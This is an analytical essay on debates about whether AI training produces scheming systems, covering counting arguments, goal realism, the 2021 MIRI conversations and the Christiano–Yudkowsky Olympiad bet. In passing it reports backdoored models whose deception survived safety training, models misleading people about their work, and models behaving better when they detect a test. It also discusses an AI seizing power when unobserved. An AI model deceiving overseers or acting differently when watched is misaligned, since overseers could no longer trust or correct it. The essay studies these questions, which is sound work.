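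Belrose and Pope take their own example from an experiment in which a network was taught to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such sums, and the network trained on 992 of them. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. Virtually all of those functions fail on the other sums, but the network still learned to add.

Networks can represent the bad functions, so the count can't exclude them as impossible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues had found such networks by rewarding them for doing badly on held-out examples. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new examples, and many were close to the good network that ordinary training finds. So ordinary training passes over bad networks that it could have reached.

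This is the test for a fully general counterargument, and the strict argument fails it, though Carlsmith had already declined to rely on that version. Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails for the same reason, because there are also "lots of ways" to memorize. The parody is less decisive against the hazy argument, which was always meant to give way to an explanation of why training doesn't produce a given outcome. After decades of experience with networks, researchers have such an explanation for memorizers. Whether anyone can explain why training wouldn't produce schemers is a separate question.

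### Equal chances of what?

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works for the faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we apply it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we should expect to see dice standing on their corners. If we apply it to the two outcomes "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%.

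*counting arguments in ai safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to show that even careful people can't always tell which possibilities to treat as equally likely. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle.

1. Pick two points on the circumference at random and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point, the chord is longer only when the other point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the answer is 1/3.
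2. Pick a point at random along a radius, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. The chord is longer if the point is less than halfway out, so the answer is 1/2.
3. Pick a point at random inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

Each of the three methods treats something different as uniform, and nothing in the question determines which one produced the chord. The post's author thinks arguments about the goals of future AI have the same gap. Counting goals requires squeezing a complicated network into a simpler space, just as a Mercator map flattens the globe and makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. People who have chosen different maps then argue "as if they're disagreeing about the territory".

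A commenter objected that people do disagree about the territory, and that the post was a "fully general argument" against assigning probabilities to anything new. The author conceded that the remark about territory was badly phrased, since people in these disputes do disagree about the world, but through models they forget they are using. In reply to the second objection, the author said that Bayesian reasoning doesn't tell people where to get their starting probabilities, and that counting goals is a poor way to get them. This answers the objection only in part, because the author had also said in the discussion that reasoning about superintelligence from first principles makes no more sense than Bertrand's question, a claim that rules out much more than counting arguments.

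Another commenter raised a better objection. There may be no single correct way to spread probability over AI goals, but almost every way that doesn't build in human values by hand gives friendly goals a tiny share. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and replied with an example from evolution. Most possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce blobs of brain, and hardly any would produce legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. We don't know whether training can produce AI that is safe for humans as easily, and counting possible goals can't settle the question. The author did accept that counting provides some evidence, which is a weaker conclusion than Belrose and Pope had claimed to show.

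A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the phrase "no evidence" in the paper's title was too strong. Belrose replied that this "seems like an isolated demand for rigor", because people say "no evidence" when there is only a negligible amount. People do speak that way, but Belrose and the critic disagreed about whether the evidence was negligible.

### Hubinger's line

Evan Hubinger, whom Carlsmith credits with much of the earlier work on scheming, said he didn't recognise his own argument in the essay. He wrote that Belrose and Pope would have basically no chance of passing his "ITT", or ideological Turing test, in which someone tries to state an opponent's view well enough that the opponent's allies can't tell the speaker disagrees with it.

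Hubinger's reply also used a deliberately bad argument. Suppose the data points lie along a straight line. The bad argument is that a learner will memorize the points, because there are many ways to memorize them and only one way to draw a line. Hubinger said the mistake is "only one way", because a huge number of programs draw the same line. Adding comments or junk that has no effect to the shortest such program produces many others. Programs that memorize every point have less room for junk, so there are fewer of them of any given length.

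His point can reverse the count for the 16 rules. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network is a file of 40 bits. Stating the right rule takes 10 bits and the other 30 do nothing, so 2^30 files contain the right rule. Each exception, such as "but say no to 1101", takes another 5 bits, which leaves 2^25 files for each rule with one exception, 2^20 for each rule with two, and so on. A file picked at random from those that fit the training data will contain the right rule 88% of the time, up from 6%.

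Belrose objected that Hubinger's formal version is no longer indifferent, because it assumes that short programs are exponentially more likely. Belrose also objected that nobody has shown that it describes real neural networks. A critic also pointed out that Hubinger had said in an earlier talk that there was essentially only one model of the perfectly aligned kind, which is hard to reconcile with counting all the ways to build it. Hubinger said he had been explaining the idea at a very high level. He agreed that counting functions doesn't work and that one should ideally count settings of a network's actual parameters, but he didn't think anyone understood those well enough to do it.

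The two sides disagreed much less on this point than their tone suggested. Both rejected the count criticized in the parody. Belrose said the correct calculation would use the actual distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights. Neither side could perform that calculation, which Hubinger would call a counting argument and Belrose said she would not.

The disagreement over the name went on for years. A reviewer on LessWrong gave *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* a "very grudging +9" for its core point, then lowered the score to +1 after a comment by Steven Byrnes. One reply to the review argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. In its example, "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on make a far longer list than "the goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" followed by whatever junk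 happens to be in memory is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness".

The reviewer answered that most lottery tickets lose, which is a good reason to expect to lose only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is near 60%. The reviewer asked what counting adds once we weight each possibility by its probability. Someone replied that the weighting is fine, but that undesirable goals still vastly outweigh desirable ones under every reasonable set of weights they could think of.

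The reviewer countered with an experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds, the program learned to fetch it. A vast number of strange rules would also have fit those few extra examples, but training didn't produce them.

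This is good evidence about coins but weaker evidence about schemers, and the four-bit network shows why. Suppose the four inputs left out of training are the ones that start with 11. The rule "yes if the first bit is 1, unless the second bit is 1 too" fits everything in training and is wrong about all four of the others. Using the invented bit counts, listing four separate exceptions took 20 bits. If this "unless" takes only 5, a randomly chosen file will be wrong about all four inputs about 3% of the time, instead of less than once in a million. A wrong rule becomes much more likely when the cases missing from training have something in common. Situations in which an AI could get away with seizing power do have something in common, and developers can't easily include real ones in training the way the researchers could move the coin.

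Belrose and Pope answer this briefly. They say that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it is no longer in a test. If that bias is strong, such conditional behaviour is less likely to arise. They add that networks behave somewhat like collections of shallow ones, which would have difficulty with long chains of strategic reasoning. From this and the failure of the counting arguments, they conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less.

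Carlsmith's 25% is odds of 1:3 and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% is odds of 1:999, a difference of a factor of 333. Some of the difference arises because Carlsmith assumes a capable, goal-directed system trained on long tasks, while Belrose and Pope are talking about future AI systems in general. Much of the rest has to be justified by those brief remarks about networks, since showing that an argument for scheming fails gives no reason to think that scheming is rare.

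### Frogs and flies

Some people might defend the counting argument by restricting the principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. If an AI's behaviour comes from a goal stored inside it, we could treat all goals as equally likely without treating all behaviours as equally likely, and the parody would no longer apply.

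Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are fundamental in this way "goal realism". Their own view, "goal reductionism", holds that talk of goals is only a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal, but there is no further fact about what the system really wants.

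Belrose and Pope use an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, when nearly all such dots in its pond are flies. Natural selection can't favor one over the other, and Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think the mistake is Fodor's, because nothing in the frog determines which of the two it is snapping at.

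They also argue that even an explicit objective inside a system may not govern what the system does. Their example is a hospital planner that asks a language model for many operation plans, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest risk. They think that, given enough plans, the planner would choose one that merely looks safe to the scorer, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than the blackmail one might expect.

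Belrose later explained that the section on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative", aimed at readers who want to keep a restricted version of the principle of indifference rather than reject it. It isn't clear that Carlsmith is one of them. The passage that Belrose and Pope quote from him, about an "engine" that pursues whatever goal sits in a "slot", describes how other people talk about schemers. Carlsmith thought it quite likely that an AI's goals would be a messy tangle of habits, and said that this would make it harder for training to turn the AI into a schemer.

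### Without the word "goal"

The worry about scheming seems to survive goal reductionism, because we can describe it without mentioning goals. A system could do what its developers want in every test, then competently do enormous damage in a situation the tests left out. The robot in the paper on tabooing "agent" that clears a garbage dump with self-replicating nanobots fits this description. 15 of the 16 rules also fit it in a small way, even though a rule about four bits has no goals.

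In a footnote, Belrose and Pope accept that an agent's goal can't change without a change in its behaviour in some possible situation. A schemer and an honest system would therefore behave differently in some situation, even if they never do in training. The disagreement is about how often training produces systems with dangerous dispositions in situations nobody has examined. Belrose and Pope write that training only has to produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to encounter. A commenter asked whether they meant the situations in training, which the commenter called "importantly different". The distinction matters most for a system that will one day have opportunities no test could offer.

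Belrose and Pope have dissolved the question of whether there is a true goal behind an AI's behaviour, at least for readers who no longer feel the need to ask it. They have also restated the question about danger, which changes the odds somewhat. If an AI has a single goal stored in one place, a badly chosen goal will make it dangerous in every new situation, because all its skills will serve that goal. If it has a tangle of habits, a failure in a new situation might be random or stupid, and a successful plot would need many habits to line up. This is a good reason to think scheming is less likely in a system made of habits.

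Reductionism about goals doesn't rule out scheming by an AI. If talk of goals only summarises behaviour, that is as true of people as of machines, and some people still lie in job interviews to get the job. One commenter thought that human test-takers, job-seekers and politicians were reason enough to take scheming seriously. A critic replied that a lookup table can also be under pressure to give good answers, so the comparison works only if AIs develop the kind of planning that humans have. That objection is fair, and answering it requires evidence about neural networks.

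Hubinger offered evidence from his own experiments. His team had trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular cue, and later safety training didn't remove the habit, even in models whose written reasoning was openly deceptive. His critic objected that the team had trained the behaviour in directly, so the result was weak evidence about deception that a model develops as a means to some other goal. Hubinger conceded that "empirically disprove" was too strong, but still thought the experiments were the best available evidence on whether training would remove deception.

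Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly reported models that mislead people about what they have done, and models that behave better when they seem to recognise a test. The o3 model's broken promises show how much a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes about its grader. These findings make it harder to argue that networks won't learn to behave well only under certain conditions. They don't vindicate the counting argument, which was about how likely training is to produce a system with plans beyond the episode. A model that adapts to its grader may have no such plans, in which case Carlsmith would class it as a reward-seeker.

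He suggested a way to tell a reward-seeker from a schemer without settling what a model really wants. Researchers would offer a model reward for openly misbehaving, make sure it believed them, and keep their word. A reward-seeker should take the offer, while a schemer has reason to turn it down and keep appearing well-behaved.

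## Asking for predictions: the 2021 MIRI conversations and the Olympiad bet

Carlsmith's offer to a suspected schemer would turn an argument about what a model wants into a forecast of what it will do. In late 2021, several researchers tried to get Yudkowsky to make forecasts, and MIRI published their written conversations, mostly chat logs, as a series. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, questioned him about why goal-directed AI would be so dangerous. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, argued with him about whether AI would improve gradually or suddenly. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, joined for the last discussion.

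### What Ngo asked for

Yudkowsky argued to Ngo that plans powerful enough to change the world need "consequentialism", by which he meant choosing actions for what they will lead to. Developers who keep selecting for impressive systems would therefore eventually get systems that reason this way. He also argued that this selection doesn't determine what goals the plans serve, and that most goals give a system reason to seek power. Shah and Yudkowsky went over a summary of this argument in the series' final log. Yudkowsky asked Shah not to call it his "main argument", since he had tailored it to Ngo's questions.

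It is based on expected utility theory, the rule that an agent should take the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. The usual argument for the rule is that agents who break it can be exploited. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap for the drink he prefers. If he starts with tea, a trader can swap it for cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, leaving him with the same drink and three pennies poorer. Yudkowsky thought that Ngo would grasp the concept only after working through a few dozen cases like this, and said he didn't know how to set the exercises.

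On 14 September 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky how far the theory's predictive successes, for instance in economics, supported it. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had shaped humans to run around the savanna, yet they had also gone to the moon. Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky said there were few, because common sense had usually led people to the same predictions already. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy orgasms, a prediction that a sceptic calls too obvious to count even though no other theory of the mind specifically makes it.

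Yudkowsky then predicted that people will want some things more than others, and will do what they think likely to get them the things they want most. He also predicted that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, that person will look for another. Ngo said that any theory could fit facts already known. Yudkowsky called this false, since some theories fit the past much better than others if one derives their predictions correctly. Ngo answered that they disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly.

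Yudkowsky was right that old facts can count as evidence. He asked Ngo to imagine organisms that wanted to roll down hills instead of wanting things connected with reproduction, and the absence of such organisms favours evolution over a theory that would allow them. But Ngo wasn't defending a theory like that. He suspected that consequentialism might matter less in the years before very powerful AI than Yudkowsky thought, and someone who believes this also expects people to want some things more than others. The likelihood ratio of Yudkowsky's examples between those two views is therefore close to one.

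Yudkowsky also argued that there are only two major cases of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that people have already seen what both did. He said anyone who refuses to reason from them will rely on some unstated theory instead. Ngo thought the shortage of cases made it more worrying that Yudkowsky's theory had predicted nothing new about either. He said people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they already have, and that he knew of roughly one reliable protection, making predictions that could fail.

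Soares, who was also in the chat, said they seemed to be going in a circle and suggested that each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual, because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type. Ngo repeated that he wasn't advocating helplessness. Neither tried the paraphrase, and they moved on to how governments would respond to AI. Asking for predictions had revealed a disagreement about what counts as evidence, but at least one of them still couldn't state the other's side.

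### Laws that name no date

A physicist who sees plans for a perpetual motion machine knows that it won't put out more energy than it takes in, even if she can't tell which bearing will seize or when. The law she relies on rules out that one result but allows countless others, so it doesn't help her predict next month's news about the machine. Similarly, a theory of goal-directed minds might rule out a safe and world-changing AI built in the ordinary way without predicting which products companies will release next year.

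Yudkowsky was careful with this comparison. He told Ngo that if the matter were one of thermodynamics, he would just say "that's a perpetual motion machine" and the debate would be over. Since it wasn't, he said how things looked to him and watched for a "miracle", his word for an unexpected development that might save humanity. He put the chance of being saved by one below 10%. He was less guarded about particular proposals. He compared asking for an AI that could do enough alignment research to save the world, but was too weak to be dangerous, to asking for "nonwet water".

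Yudkowsky later argued in public comments, reproduced in Shah and Yudkowsky's log, that Ngo was treating two kinds of idea as one. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it earned trust by leading astronomers to Neptune. Probability theory is closer to arithmetic, which people don't judge by such discoveries. Yudkowsky imagined someone asking Newton to prove that calculus was powerful by using it to produce a valuable object, as alchemists were supposed to do. He thought the sensible question was how Newton knew that the planets moved in a way his calculus described, and that Ngo should similarly ask how anyone knows that real AI systems will come close to the abstraction.

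Adam Shimi, who had earlier tried to make deconfusion testable, discussed Yudkowsky's idea of deep knowledge in *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*. Yudkowsky calls a pattern "deep" if it is a simple structure that carries over to cases very unlike the ones where people found it, whereas a rule of thumb tends to fail outside familiar cases. Shimi read him as valuing deep knowledge because it shrinks the space of hypotheses before anyone runs a test. His example was Einstein, who found the right equations among millions of possible formulations by checking a couple of numbers, so something must already have excluded nearly all the others. The ordinary rules of science can't do this, because they only require that a hypothesis be falsifiable, and millions of hypotheses meet that requirement.

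That explains how someone could reasonably be confident before the experiments are in, but not how an onlooker can tell whose confidence to trust. Shimi went on to ask how people know they have found good deep knowledge. Einstein at least had the couple of numbers. One reader complained that Yudkowsky kept telling people they couldn't understand without doing the homework but couldn't say what the homework was, which amounted to "Trust me".

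Ngo's reply to Yudkowsky gave a better reason for his request than he had given in the chat. He accepted that it would be silly to demand predictions from calculus, because its application to planets is defined clearly enough to leave little room for confusion. Consequentialism was different because the abstraction was in Yudkowsky's head and not in Ngo's. Hearing Yudkowsky say that his theory predicted something was much like hearing the investor George Soros say that "reflexivity" predicted it, because Ngo couldn't tell whether the concept was definite enough to predict anything. A full explanation would have been best. Without one, Ngo wanted impressive advance predictions, because he doubted that Soros could supply any. He compared this to asking people to bet, which helps to separate real predictions from stories they make up afterwards.

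He thought evolution lay halfway between calculus and a new physical theory. It is well established in biology, but people easily misuse it when they apply it to culture.

Yudkowsky's own record already contained an example of the danger. In 2008 he had argued with Robin Hanson that an AI could become very powerful by improving its own design. By 2021 AI had advanced a long way by a different route, with companies training networks on far more hardware. Yudkowsky said that his argument still held for self-improvement, but that he had missed an easier way for Hanson's objections to fail. Ngo replied that the argument had an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant first. Yudkowsky agreed and said that one should learn to state such premises. The physicist faces the same risk. She is right that no machine creates energy, but her forecast that this one will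 stop is wrong if it has an outside power supply.

One participant in the comments offered a testable prediction. Bacteria can often convert one nutrient into another and back again, and doing both at once wastes energy. If a cell uses its resources efficiently, it should be possible at any given time to assign every chemical in it a value so that the cell suppresses each reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. He knew of no results on this. If a cell broke the rule, he would expect the apparent waste to have a use that biologists hadn't noticed. If they looked and found none, he would count that as strong evidence against the theory. This answer limits the escape clause that another commenter had worried about. A successful test would support the theory for bacteria, though, and Ngo would still need to know whether it describes the AI systems that companies will build.

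Yudkowsky made a complaint similar to Ngo's. He thought optimists stayed vague so that their plans could change depending on the question. For example, an optimist proposes an AI that "just helps humans". When asked how powerful it is, the optimist pictures it designing protein factories, but when asked how safe it is, he pictures it giving a mathematician a hint. Yudkowsky wanted him to choose one picture and keep to it. Yudkowsky and Ngo each wanted the other to be specific enough that his idea wouldn't fit every answer, and neither got enough detail.

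### Looking for something to bet on

Shah agreed with much of Yudkowsky's argument but expected AI to become dangerous by a different path. He thought systems would rely on heuristics that gradually became less shallow until they amounted to the planning Yudkowsky feared, while Yudkowsky seemed to expect a sharper change. This difference might lead them to make different predictions about the years before the danger arrives.

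Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) spent part of that autumn looking for predictions on which they disagreed. Christiano had argued in 2018 that the main disagreement was about the time before superintelligent AI, and that a "slow takeoff" means AI affects the world more, and sooner. Yudkowsky thought this framing disingenuous. He also described people on the gradual side as having been misled by Hanson in 2008 and then caught off guard by AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3. Christiano found this condescending and said GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and wanted predictions on record so that in five years they would not both be claiming to have been right all along.

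Yudkowsky also discussed GPT-3 with Ngo. He granted that it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, which he thought close to Christiano's, because Amodei seemed to have predicted something like it in advance. So he gave Amodei some credit for the kind of successful prediction that Ngo wanted from him.

Finding a bet proved hard. In a comment on the post that eventually announced one, Yudkowsky listed things that he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own. They included the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't expect the last two either, at least until after the danger had passed or struck. He was willing to bet on growth, and gave a chance of more than 25% that the economy would grow by over 10% a year for four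 consecutive years before 2045. (Four years at exactly 10% make the economy 46% larger, well short of double.)

Yudkowsky would have had trouble collecting on a bet about growth, because if he was right, the world would end before the growth arrived. Christiano suggested paying him once the end looked too close for four more years of progress, but called this "kind of unsatisfying". They also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve before "the end of days".

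Yudkowsky and Christiano did find something to bet on in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two days. Researchers had proposed a "grand challenge" of building an AI that could win a gold medal there. During the argument, someone mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance of happening by 2025. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was at least 16%. Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, at first thought it totally out of reach, but he raised his estimate after looking up old problems and the scores needed for medals.

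### The terms

In February 2022, Christiano (2022) set out the resulting bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than 8% to an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and listed Yudkowsky's probability as above 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the challenge's time limits. Christiano separately gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or was algebra in a year when problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases it would be problem 3. Yudkowsky gave no number for this. They staked their credit as forecasters rather than money.

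Christiano saw a problem with "above 16%". If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky might feel that he had been much more confident than 16% and deserved more credit. If his true figure was 50%, a gold would favour him by 50 to 8, but the absence of one would favour Christiano by 92 to 50. Christiano asked him to state any higher figure beforehand, so that Yudkowsky would also risk more. After emailing him, Christiano settled on 16% flat.

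He also said that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden one, from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. A silver or bronze would not change his views. The post has no matching list from Yudkowsky, who stressed in his comment that they had reached this question only after he had named the larger ones.

Several readers thought the contest was a poor test of anything deep. One, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, expected that software could already solve most Olympiad geometry problems. He thought that also solving an easy combinatorics problem and one suitable problem in algebra or number theory might be enough for gold in a lucky year. In 2015, he estimated, a specialised program might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the hard problem 6. Christiano agreed that luck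 mattered and that the bet allowed several chances to get lucky.

### Thirty-five points

As the 2025 contest approached, traders on Manifold's play-money market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, argued over what would count. Christiano wrote out his conditions for conceding. The developers had to choose their system before the contest and could not run a hundred attempts and report the best. Proofs could be formal or in ordinary language, but partial credit would not count. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The two men had also worded their predictions differently, with Yudkowsky speaking of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have put the chance at 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

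OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. Willison (2025) wrote at the time, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, that an experimental language model had worked through the problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6, each scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs.

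The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with those of human contestants, because students who got extra days, worked as a team or submitted only their best attempts might rise from bronze to gold. Christiano's conditions addressed some of this by limiting the time and forbidding picking a winner from repeated runs, though a system could consider many proofs internally before choosing one.

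Christiano confirmed that the gold counted, and the market resolved to yes. Readers of the original post had already called it a win for Yudkowsky, one of them citing his phrase about "technical capability". Before the results, Christiano had described public progress in AI mathematics as near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so the evidence was already against him on this question. He blamed his early, much lower estimates on a tendency to overrate how hard things are in one's own field. He had corrected those estimates within a week, before any new AI result, so he didn't think they showed much about AI forecasting.

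In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the outcome less than clear-cut, since Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. This is fair to Christiano's 4% forecast, but that forecast can't be scored against Yudkowsky's view because Yudkowsky never gave a number. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem-proving program would get lucky in a year with a low threshold. Instead, two language models won gold by writing ordinary proofs, in a year when gold required five complete solutions.

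Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals showed little about progress because, by bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If so, AI had reached this level before July, and the choice of problems helped determine whether the contest would show it. Yudkowsky still won, since both men were forecasting a medal, but the medal would then be weaker evidence of a sudden jump.

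### What one bit is worth

The bet's likelihood ratio is Yudkowsky's probability of the gold divided by Christiano's:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Forecasters call a factor of two one bit, and Christiano had promised Yudkowsky one bit for a win. Without a gold, the ratio of their probabilities would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Whoever gives an unlikely event the higher probability gains more if it happens than they lose if it doesn't, but they should expect to lose most of the time.

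Taken literally, this means that anyone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. Christiano originally said this in the post. A reader objected that it was far too strong, because neither man had put much work into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead. Christiano moved the passage to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as a prescription, because each of them had thought about the question for a few hours at most and people want to know whose overall view of AI is right.

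How much a gold should change the probability of a hard takeoff depends on a different ratio, the chance of a gold if takeoff will be hard divided by the chance if it will be gradual. Christiano's move from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff changes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so he was treating a gold as about 2.3 times as likely under a hard takeoff as under a gradual one. Since he gave a gold an 8% chance overall, this implies a chance of about 13% under a hard takeoff and 6% under a gradual one.

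That seems too much, given what else he wrote. In the same post he called the bet mostly a "brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it gave little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving, or about extrapolating trends, since there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. With the reader's 1.05 instead, the odds go from 3 : 7 to 3.15 : 7, and the probability of a hard takeoff rises from 30% to 31%.

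The estimated chance of doom moves even less, because catastrophe isn't certain after a hard takeoff and is still possible after a gradual one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% after a hard takeoff and 20% after a gradual one. If she gives a hard takeoff a 30% chance, her total is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%. Christiano's full update raises that total to 30%, and the smaller update raises it to 26.2%. Someone who thought both kinds of takeoff were equally dangerous wouldn't change her estimate at all.

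Several bets would provide more evidence than one, and Christiano said he would have preferred a larger set. Someone who gives Yudkowsky's whole picture a 1% chance would need seven independent results, each twice as likely if the picture is right than if it is wrong, to think it more likely than not. The two men had found only one question to bet on, about the Mathematical Olympiad, and even that had drifted from their original argument. After the market resolved, one reader wrote that they had lost track of which models of AI had produced the disagreement.

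## The charge that predictions of doom cannot be tested, 2024 to 2026

Ngo and Christiano asked Yudkowsky for forecasts in 2021 to find out where they disagreed with him. Later critics also asked him for forecasts, and treated the lack of an answer as a reason to reject his view. Yudkowsky had faulted phlogiston theory because chemists could use it only to explain fires they had already seen, and the critics thought his theory of AI had the same fault.

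### A comment on MIRI's strategy

When MIRI published its communications strategy in 2024, Matthew Barnett wrote a long comment welcoming its bluntness and disagreeing with MIRI's view of the risk. As he understood it, several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He put it below 20%. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely predicted anything new about the years before doom, which made their theories look unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. He argued that if their picture of the world supported such sweeping claims, they should be able to derive some earlier prediction from it that would help others check it.

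The prediction that everyone will die rules out many outcomes, so it passes the test in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent*. That test sets no deadline, but Barnett wanted a check that people could make while there was still time to act on the result.

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answered that endpoints are easier to predict than the points along the way. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasts usually get worse further into the future. Other commenters offered cases where Yudkowsky's answer holds. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Someone who can't predict a single move by the chess program Stockfish can still be sure of losing to it. Another commenter noted that we can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. That example supports Barnett's objection, because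 anyone who forecasts the climate of 2100 also forecasts the climate of 2040 and 2070. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand.

The atom and the chess program are predictable because people have watched many atoms decay and many players lose to the program, but nobody has watched a superintelligence. Barnett also thought the chess comparison assumed too much. He asked why creating an AGI would mean playing a zero-sum game against it, why all the humans would be on one side and all the AIs on the other, and whether "winning" meant killing everyone or only ending up with more resources.

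### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Alex Turner, who had criticised the field's use of "reward", added an argument from Bayes' rule. MIRI's researchers had grown more confident over the years. If observations caused this, they must have been more likely if MIRI was right than if it was wrong. Different observations would then have made the researchers less confident, so their theory had been testable. Yet in his experience, people sympathetic to MIRI denied that it was testable.

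One reply was that mathematicians learn things by thinking, without observing anything new. Another commenter said he had become more pessimistic by watching people keep giving bad reasons for their views and by noticing more flaws in their plans. He therefore predicted that researchers would continue to have no clear theory of alignment. That prediction could turn out to be false, but plenty of people who expect AI to go well would make it too.

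Daniel Kokotajlo, who described his own views as a less extreme version of MIRI's, thought critics were misusing the word "unfalsifiable". He argued that a theory can only be tested against a rival, so if two theories predict the same events until it is too late, neither can be tested before then, and it makes no sense to hold this against just one of them. He suggested asking separately whether the people defending a theory dodge bets and specific forecasts, as fortune-tellers do. He thought MIRI did better on this than the average intellectual, though worse than some others who worry about AI. Barnett did not extend his complaint to Kokotajlo, who had published detailed forecasts.

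Someone objected that the relation isn't symmetric. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes the theory that he never will, but if he doesn't, that refutes neither this theory nor the theory that he will return someday. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is slight evidence against one, and that this evidence adds up.

Slight evidence is probably the most that either side can expect from any one event. Suppose someone gives the doom theory a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 : 4, and a new model then misbehaves in a way its developers didn't expect. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the probability of this was 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.8 if it is false, since even optimists expect some surprises. Then the new odds are

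1/4 × 0.9/0.8 = 9/32

The probability is 9/41, or about 22%. If the model had behaved perfectly, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1/0.2, and the probability would have fallen to 11%. The theory is therefore testable, as Turner said, but the outcome both sides expected hardly changes the probability.

When two theories make the same predictions, observations don't change the odds between them, so people have to argue about the starting odds. Barnett based his on the history of technology, which has not caused doom so far. A commenter asked what law of nature guarantees that progress won't cause doom tomorrow just because it hasn't yet. The exchange was another case of "reference class tennis", a dispute over which past cases to base a forecast on.

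Another commenter thought no one could ever test the claim that almost any goal, pursued competently enough, leads to everyone's death, even if the claim is true. A simulated world simple enough for a conclusive experiment usually has few resources worth seizing. It also tends to have a short formula for whether its "humans" are dead, so the experimenter can add a penalty for killing them. The real world has plenty of resources and no such formula. He concluded that the lack of a test is evidence neither for nor against the claim.

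### A book of parables

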